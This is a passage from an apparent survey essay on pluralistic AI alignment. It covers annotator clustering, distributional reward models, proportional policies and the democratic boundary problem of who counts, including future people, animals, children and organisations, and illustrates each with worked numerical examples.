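Clustering helped users in Britain, the smallest group at 15% of users, but slightly hurt those in Indonesia and Mexico. Chidambaram and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the margin by which a model favours the chosen answer. The clusters did better on this measure than even the true labels, and they suggest that the method found real differences within countries. This is plausible, but a larger margin may only mean that a model is more confident, and the accuracy figures are mixed.

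They tested the theory about three-way choices on their personality data. Each simulated user answered once, and two of the three personalities had exactly opposite tastes. Accuracy for those two was 51.5% and 55.0% with pairs, close to chance, and rose to 58.4% for both with three-way choices. Models trained on a large dataset with the true labels reached 76% to 77%, so a third option helps but is a poor substitute for knowing more about each person.

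### A spread of rewards instead of groups

Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid forming groups. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of rewards for each response instead of a single number, and one version does this by estimating a mean and a variance. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that people may disagree about a response for reasons missing from the data.

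The range doesn't show who disagrees, so it can't identify the players in a bargain. It also depends on the same comparisons, and if every pair splits 50–50, the fitted means are equal and any variances fit the data equally well. The version with a mean and a variance also can't represent the cycle in the three-group example, because a response with a higher mean always wins a majority against one with a lower mean.

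A developer could instead fit a small collection of reward functions whose combined choices match the pooled shares, an option Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey. This preserves disagreement without sorting annotators into clusters. But in the earlier example, population A's two rankings and population B's three match the data equally well. Bargaining among the fitted reward functions would select $y_2$ with one collection and $y_1$ with the other, and neither collection has to correspond to actual people.

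### What pooled comparisons show about group sizes

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, ask what a developer can still learn about group sizes without any labels. They define a group as everyone with the same favourite response. All members of the group that favours $y_k$ prefer it to every alternative, so the group's share $w_k$ can't exceed the support for $y_k$ in any comparison:

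$$w_k \;\le\; \min_{y \neq y_k} P(y_k \succ y)$$

The upper limits for populations A and B are 60%, 40% and 40%. A's true shares (60%, 0% and 40%) and B's (20%, 40% and 40%) are both within these limits.

In the three-group example, the limits are 40%, 35% and 25%. They add up to 100%, so each group must be as large as its limit. The pooled comparisons are therefore enough to work out every group's size. They are also enough to work out the full rankings, because only one set of rankings with those sizes produces the observed shares. Both results require everyone to have a strict ranking and answer without error. If 10% of answers were random, the limits would rise to 41%, 36.5% and 27.5%, and the sizes would be uncertain again.

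Kim and colleagues then look for a policy that meets four conditions:

- Monotonicity: moving a response up in people's rankings never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: the policy favours a response that everyone prefers.
- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each group's favourite is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the group's population share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: by misreporting, a group can't raise its favourite's probability above $\gamma_1 w_k + \gamma_2$, where $\gamma_1$ is positive and the two constants add up to 1.

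With $\gamma_1 = 0.5$, for example, a group with 20% of the population could never push its favourite above 60%. Standard reward training fails the last two conditions, and the pooled equilibrium fails those two and monotonicity. Random dictatorship, which follows one randomly chosen person's favourite, meets all four. But no method can reproduce random dictatorship from pairwise shares alone, because it would never choose $y_2$ in population A but would choose $y_2$ 40% of the time in B.

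One simple compromise makes each response's probability proportional to its upper limit. In both A and B, it chooses the three responses about 43%, 29% and 29% of the time, so every group's favourite gets at least 71% of the group's share. In the three-group example, the probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%, the same as following a randomly chosen person. Kim and colleagues also propose an adjustable version that moves from proportional results towards the Condorcet winner. They test their approach on recommendation tasks and language models.

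Like random dictatorship, proportionality here depends only on first choices, so it can miss good compromises. The definition also suits a short list of answers better than open-ended text, where almost everyone could have a different favourite wording. Because the groups depend on the prompt, two people in the same group on one question may disagree on the next.

### Does the choice of raters change the model?

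If groups disagree, the mix of annotators should affect the trained model even when the data don't label the groups. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this by changing the ratio of two simulated groups and training one reward model on all the data. The table shows how often that model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
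| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage has occurred by a ratio of 2:1, where the reward model is already slightly worse than random guessing for the minority. Language models trained on these rewards follow the same pattern. Judged by the minority's standard, their win rate against the starting model fell from 52% at 1:1 to 45% at 10:1, while max–min training on the inferred groups reached 60%. These comparisons used only 50 prompts, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

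In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali and colleagues (2026) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, covering toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were about 28% higher from conservative participants than from liberal participants, and 44% higher from Black participants than from White participants. Models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

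Those percentages compare the ratings, not the finished models. Ali and colleagues also found that preserving disagreement among raters during training reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on majority votes, and that a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no format. Recruiting a varied set of raters may therefore achieve little if a majority vote then removes their differences.

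### Demographic groups and groups formed by opinion

Demographic groups have some practical advantages over clusters of people who give similar answers. A developer can recruit members of a demographic group, compare their numbers with a census and ask them whether the results seem fair. People don't know which cluster they belong to, and the clusters may change when the developer asks different questions. But clusters can pick up differences that nobody thought to ask about, and Chidambaram and colleagues point out that the factors behind people's preferences are hard to anticipate.

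Demographic labels also hide disagreement within groups when one reward model represents everyone under a label. Opinion clusters reduce this problem but don't remove it. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that preferences probably vary continuously, so a cluster's boundary may separate people who nearly agree, while the cluster's reward model may average over people who disagree.

Most people also belong to several groups, which can make a policy look fairer than it is. Suppose a population contains equal numbers of young urban, young rural, old urban and old rural people. A policy gives the young urban and old rural people a value of 1 and everyone else 0. The averages for young, old, urban and rural people are all 0.50, so no player is worse off than another under a max–min rule with those four groups as players, although half the population gets nothing. Making each combination a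 separate player fixes this case, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and each combination has less data.

The probabilities in EM don't solve the problem of overlapping membership. The model assumes that each annotator belongs to exactly one cluster, so a split of 85% and 15% means that it is uncertain which cluster that is, not that the annotator belongs to both. A developer could start the clustering from demographic labels, as Chidambaram and colleagues suggest, and then ask some members of each resulting group several more questions to check whether they agree.

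## Who should count when stakeholders cannot be listed?

Clustering can find groups only among people who have answered questions. An AI system also affects people nobody asked, animals and infants that can't answer, and people who aren't born yet. A developer can't use an equilibrium to decide whether to count them, because the players must be chosen before the game can be solved. In the pooled game the players are policies, but the payoffs are shares of what Halpern and colleagues call a target population of annotators, so someone also has to choose that population first. As before, figures without a named source are new calculations.

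### A vote on the list needs voters

One democratic answer is to let people vote on whom to include. Suppose a fourth group, which nobody surveyed, ranks $y_3$ first, $y_2$ second and $y_1$ last, and would make up 30% of the enlarged population. If the developer includes this group, $y_2$ narrowly beats both alternatives. The pooled equilibrium then changes from giving $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30% to always giving $y_2$.

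| Group | Value without the fourth group | Value with it | Vote on including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Against |
| G2 | 0.35 | 1.00 | For |
| G3 | 0.55 | 0.00 | Against |
| Fourth group | 0.40 | 0.50 | For |

If only the three surveyed groups vote, 65% are against including the fourth, but 54.5% are in favour if all four vote. Each electorate votes to keep itself as it is, so the vote can't show which electorate is right. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) calls this "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". He points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them.

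Democratic theorists call the question of who should have a say the boundary problem. Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* lists three main answers: everyone a decision affects, everyone subject to it, or people who share national, social or cultural ties. The first answer, which seems a natural choice for AI, is circular because who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* avoids the circle by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for many decisions means nearly everyone in the world.

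Critics reply that a principle this broad no longer draws a boundary. They also doubt that someone with a slight interest in a decision should have as much say as someone with a lot at stake. The same problem arises with AI, and *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) asks whether everyone is a stakeholder once a system is open to the public. Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds both the affected and the subjected principles unsatisfactory. He argues that we should settle three questions together: who decides, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues are open for decision. A developer could follow this advice by narrowing the system, since it is easier to determine who should have a say in a tax helpline for one country's residents than in a general chatbot.

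Another approach is to tighten the definition of a stakeholder. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) tests definitions on awkward cases, such as the owner of a for-profit prison, who has a financial interest in a system but perhaps no claim to shape it. It borrows the criteria of legitimacy, power and urgency from earlier stakeholder research. A party is legitimate if the system has a moral or contractual obligation to it. This criterion may well exclude the prison owner, but someone must first judge what the system owes to whom, because computing an equilibrium cannot settle that question.

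Baum divides the designer's task into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Equilibrium methods mostly deal with aggregation. His example of a standing decision is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Driving faster saves them time but uses more energy, and he cites a study in which the car's programming changed its energy efficiency per mile by 13%. If the car learns only from its passengers, it leaves out the views of everyone else affected by the environmental harm.

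### Future people

A game needs a fixed set of players, but some decisions affect who will exist. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. Choosing B would bring 50 more people into existence, all of whom would prefer B. After A, 60 of 100 people would approve of the choice, and after B, 90 of 150 would, so either option would have majority support among the people who exist once it is chosen. Baum describes a similar case in which an extremely powerful AI runs the world according to humanity's values. Most people might prefer to stay as they are, so whether technologically enhanced "posthumans" ever exist could depend on whether the designer counted them from the start.

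Bargaining adds a further problem because every party needs a fallback, which is the utility it gets without an agreement. That utility is unclear for people who will exist only if the parties agree.

The usual substitute is a proxy, a living person or institution that votes on behalf of future people. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Arrhenius) treats how to represent them as a separate boundary problem. The main objection is that future people can't choose, correct or dismiss their proxy. Their number also makes it hard to decide how much weight the proxy should have. Earth may stay habitable for a few billion years, so with one vote per future person, the proxy would outvote everyone alive and get its favourite response every time in the pooled game. A smaller fixed weight avoids this, but it needs a justification other than headcount.

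Without a proxy, how much future people count depends on how much living people care about them, which is hard to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people discounted future gains and losses at yearly rates from −6% to infinity. At a negative rate, the future matters more than the present, and at an infinite rate it doesn't matter at all. He attributes much of this spread to differences in method, so a developer could reach almost any conclusion by choosing which survey to use. In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, he notes that people could also try to change who is in society, for example through fertility policy.

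### Animals and young children

Animals and young children have interests but can't say which of two responses they prefer, so they can't supply the pairwise comparisons that these games use as payoffs. Baum notes that researchers can observe a cow's behaviour or scan its brain, but they would need sweeping assumptions to infer its values from the results. Whether to include animals could have large effects if robots take over farm work. Robots that learn only from a farm's managers might treat livestock worse than human workers do. If they also learned from the animals, they might find kinder methods or even conclude that the animals should go free.

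Parents are the obvious trustees for children. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and Baum thinks that excluding them may do little harm if their parents count, because parents invest so much in their children. But children don't always share their parents' views, and he notes that young people tend to be more accepting of gay and transgender people. Letting parents vote for their children also shifts power between adults. If every member of G2 had one child and nobody else had any, G2's votes would double. As with the stake weights, this would give G2 a majority and its favourite response every time, whatever the children preferred.

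A constraint outside the game needs no reports or weights. A developer could forbid the model to help anyone abuse a child or an animal, however many players want it to. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) proposes a general "floor" of this kind, under which the model should aim at competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and people's differing values should count only above that floor. The main objection to any such constraint is that somebody has to write it, and those it binds may have had no say. This floor would also do little for livestock, because much of what happens on factory farms is legal.

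*Positive Alignment* (2026) argues for explicitly weighing animals' flourishing against human prosperity. It warns that AI systems will otherwise tend to serve the preferences that are easiest to read or have the most money behind them. The warning seems right for methods that learn only from comparisons, but explicit weighing puts animals back into the game with a weight that humans chose.

### Organisations whose members disagree

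A charity or trade union can answer a questionnaire, but it may have no consistent ranking to report, because its members' majority preferences can form a cycle. Suppose a union's members divide in the same proportions as the three groups, and the chair holds a vote between two responses, then another between the winner and the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Union's reported favourite |
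|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ against $y_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_1$ against $y_3$ | $y_3$ |
| $y_2$ against $y_3$ | $y_2$ | $y_2$ against $y_1$ | $y_1$ |
| $y_3$ against $y_1$ | $y_3$ | $y_3$ against $y_2$ | $y_2$ |

The response that the chair holds back until the last vote always wins. A representative who speaks for the union gives the developer a clear ranking, but that ranking may reflect the order of the votes more than the members' views.

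Registering the members one by one avoids this, but some claims belong to an organisation as a whole, such as a publisher's copyright. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that copyright holders might have a veto, even if most users would enjoy a model that copies protected stories. An organisation with a veto only has to decide whether to object, not rank every response. But vetoes can rule out every option. In the three-group example, every response is some group's last choice, so if each group could veto one response, none might be left.

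### People whose preferences the system changes

In the games described so far, payoffs stay the same while the policy changes. But *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that developers collect preferences once and train on that snapshot, while users and the world keep changing. The system itself may cause some of the change.

Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, and a year of using a system wins over a fifth of those who disliked its answers. If the developer starts with A, support for A rises to 64%. Starting with B instead would raise support for B from 45% to 56%. Either way, a survey at the end of the year would show majority support for the developer's choice. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that a standard based on satisfying preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gets their agreement by shaping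 what they want.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider several substitutes. A system could serve people's current preferences, but this risks shifting those preferences in undesirable ways. It could also entrench preferences that people formed by adapting to oppressive or addictive surroundings. A second option is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as separate parties and aggregate their preferences, but this again raises the problem of how to weight the parties. A third is to forbid illegitimate influence on people's values. The main objection is that it is unclear where legitimate influence ends, since good teachers and good advertisers both change what people want.

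### Moral theories as players

If some stakeholders can't take part, moral theories could replace them as players in the bargaining model. A theory that gives weight to animals or future people can represent their interests without their input. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, study bargaining between theories as a way for one person to act when unsure which theory is right. Each theory's ratings of the options replace utilities, and its weight in the Nash product is the person's credence in it, which is the probability they give to its being true.

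A simpler rule is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but its result depends on how one counts theories. Suppose someone gives 60% credence to a theory that counts only people and 40% to one that also counts animals. They would follow the people-only theory. If they noticed that this theory came in two versions and gave each 30%, they would follow the theory that also counts animals, although their overall view hadn't changed.

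The weighted product avoids this. If the two versions value every option alike, their factors multiply to give the original factor, since $x^{0.3} \times x^{0.3} = x^{0.6}$. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this clone independence. It matches the earlier result that splitting a group changes nothing if its branches share one vote.

One of their examples has two theories and three options. Option A is worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, C is the reverse, and B is worth 0.7 to both. With fallbacks of zero, the weighted bargain results in B whenever the first theory's credence is between 30% and 70%. Following the more credible theory would never result in B. Dropping the weights and entering the first theory three times would change the result from B to a mix that gives A 17% of the time.

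The choice of fallback is still open, because theories have no real state of disagreement to return to. If the first theory has 90% credence and the fallback values are zero, the bargain gives A 67% of the time and B otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also consider a fallback that draws a theory at random, with probabilities equal to the credences, and takes that theory's top-ranked option. This raises A's share to 84%. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one form of maximising expected moral value, but in the later published version they call the comparison an open question.

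Even a satisfactory bargain between moral theories would leave open whose credences to use. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish combining moral considerations from combining people's views. A developer's 10% confidence that fish matter morally is a different kind of number from the share of survey respondents who say they do, even if that share is also 10%. Using the developer's credences gives the developer sole control over the weights, while using the public's again requires deciding who belongs to the public.

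### Agreed norms for each role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI with standards for its role instead of with preferences. They argue that annotators comparing two answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than reporting what they would want as users, so their choices are evidence about the standard for a particular role. On this view, a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant. "All relevant stakeholders" should negotiate these standards.

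People can agree on limits without agreeing on a ranking of every outcome, so this approach requires less agreement than aggregation does. An agreed role that forbids an assistant to harm third parties also gives some protection to stakeholders nobody consulted. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) support this view in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, claiming that societies stay together through ways of resolving conflict, despite disagreements that no argument will remove.

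Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have three answers for cases where people can't agree:

- Developers could use norms that the parties *would* agree to, which reduces the need for actual negotiation.
- Where a system has little effect on outsiders, each party could run its own.
- Where outsiders face serious harm, the parties may at least agree on minimum safety standards.

Hypothetical agreement is the most useful of these for future people, who can't attend a negotiation. But someone has to imagine what they would agree to, and that person has much the same power as a proxy.

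Kazeev and Phan object that a negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. Where bribery is normal, the parties might agree that an assistant should help with informal payments. Kazeev and Phan's floor would rule this out before negotiations began. This is a serious objection to a purely procedural approach, but someone has to set the floor too. Kazeev and Phan want to judge it by outside benchmarks, such as forecasting scores, which people also have to choose. By Baum's definition, when designers alone decide which ethical view to build in, only they have standing.

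*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also observes that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as more people count. A norm that everyone accepts may therefore require very little. In the three-group example, a norm of always giving balanced summaries would give G3 its last choice, so G3 would have no reason to accept it unless G3 gained on other questions. Role-based norms make the list of stakeholders less important, because people outside the negotiation can still benefit from the limits it sets, but they don't remove the need for one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that there has to be a "we" to endorse the norms.

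### When an omitted group would change the result

A developer may not need to know exactly how large an omitted group is. We can test this by varying the fourth group's share of the total weight while keeping its ranking of $y_3$, $y_2$ and $y_1$.

| Fourth group's share | $y_1$, $y_2$, $y_3$ | G1 | G2 | G3 | Fourth group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 50%, 20%, 30% | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
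| 10% | 44%, 35%, 21% | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 33%, 60%, 7% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 30% | 0%, 100%, 0% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The pooled equilibrium changes at two thresholds as the fourth group grows. Among the people surveyed, $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by 30 points, so the fourth group reverses that result once it has more than 30 members for every 100 people surveyed, which is 3/13 of the total, or about 23%. Between that share and one third, the model always gives $y_2$. The people surveyed also prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$ by 50 points, and the fourth group reverses that result once it has more than 50 members per 100 surveyed, or one third of the total. Above that share, the model always gives $y_3$.

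An estimate that the group makes up 35% to 45% of the total is enough for the developer to choose a policy, because every share in that range gives the same one. An estimate of 28% to 38% is equally precise, but the policy changes at one third, so the developer would need better data. The same test helps when the right weight is disputed, as it is for future people. If every weight anyone defends is above one third, the parties can stop arguing about the weight and discuss what the group would prefer.

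A cruder version works when the group's preferences are unknown. An omitted group can't reverse a majority whose margin, in percentage points, is larger than the group's size per 100 people surveyed. If one response beats every alternative by at least 20 points, no omitted group smaller than a sixth of the total can change the pooled equilibrium. When the majorities form a cycle, this shows only that each majority keeps its direction. The equilibrium probabilities can still change considerably, as the second row of the table shows.

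Adding a missing group to the survey doesn't guarantee that its members will benefit. In that row, when the fourth group is small, at 10% or 20%, it does slightly worse than if the developer had left it out. The probability of $y_3$ depends on the margin by which $y_1$ beats $y_2$, and the group reduces that margin by preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$.

The thresholds apply when all the group's members share one ranking and training reaches the unpenalised equilibrium. Other rules may respond more gradually. Under Nash bargaining with population weights and fallbacks of zero, raising the fourth group's share from 30% to 40% increases the probability of $y_3$ only from 43% to 48%. A developer who uses that rule needs a reasonable estimate of the group's size, but a small error has little effect on the result.
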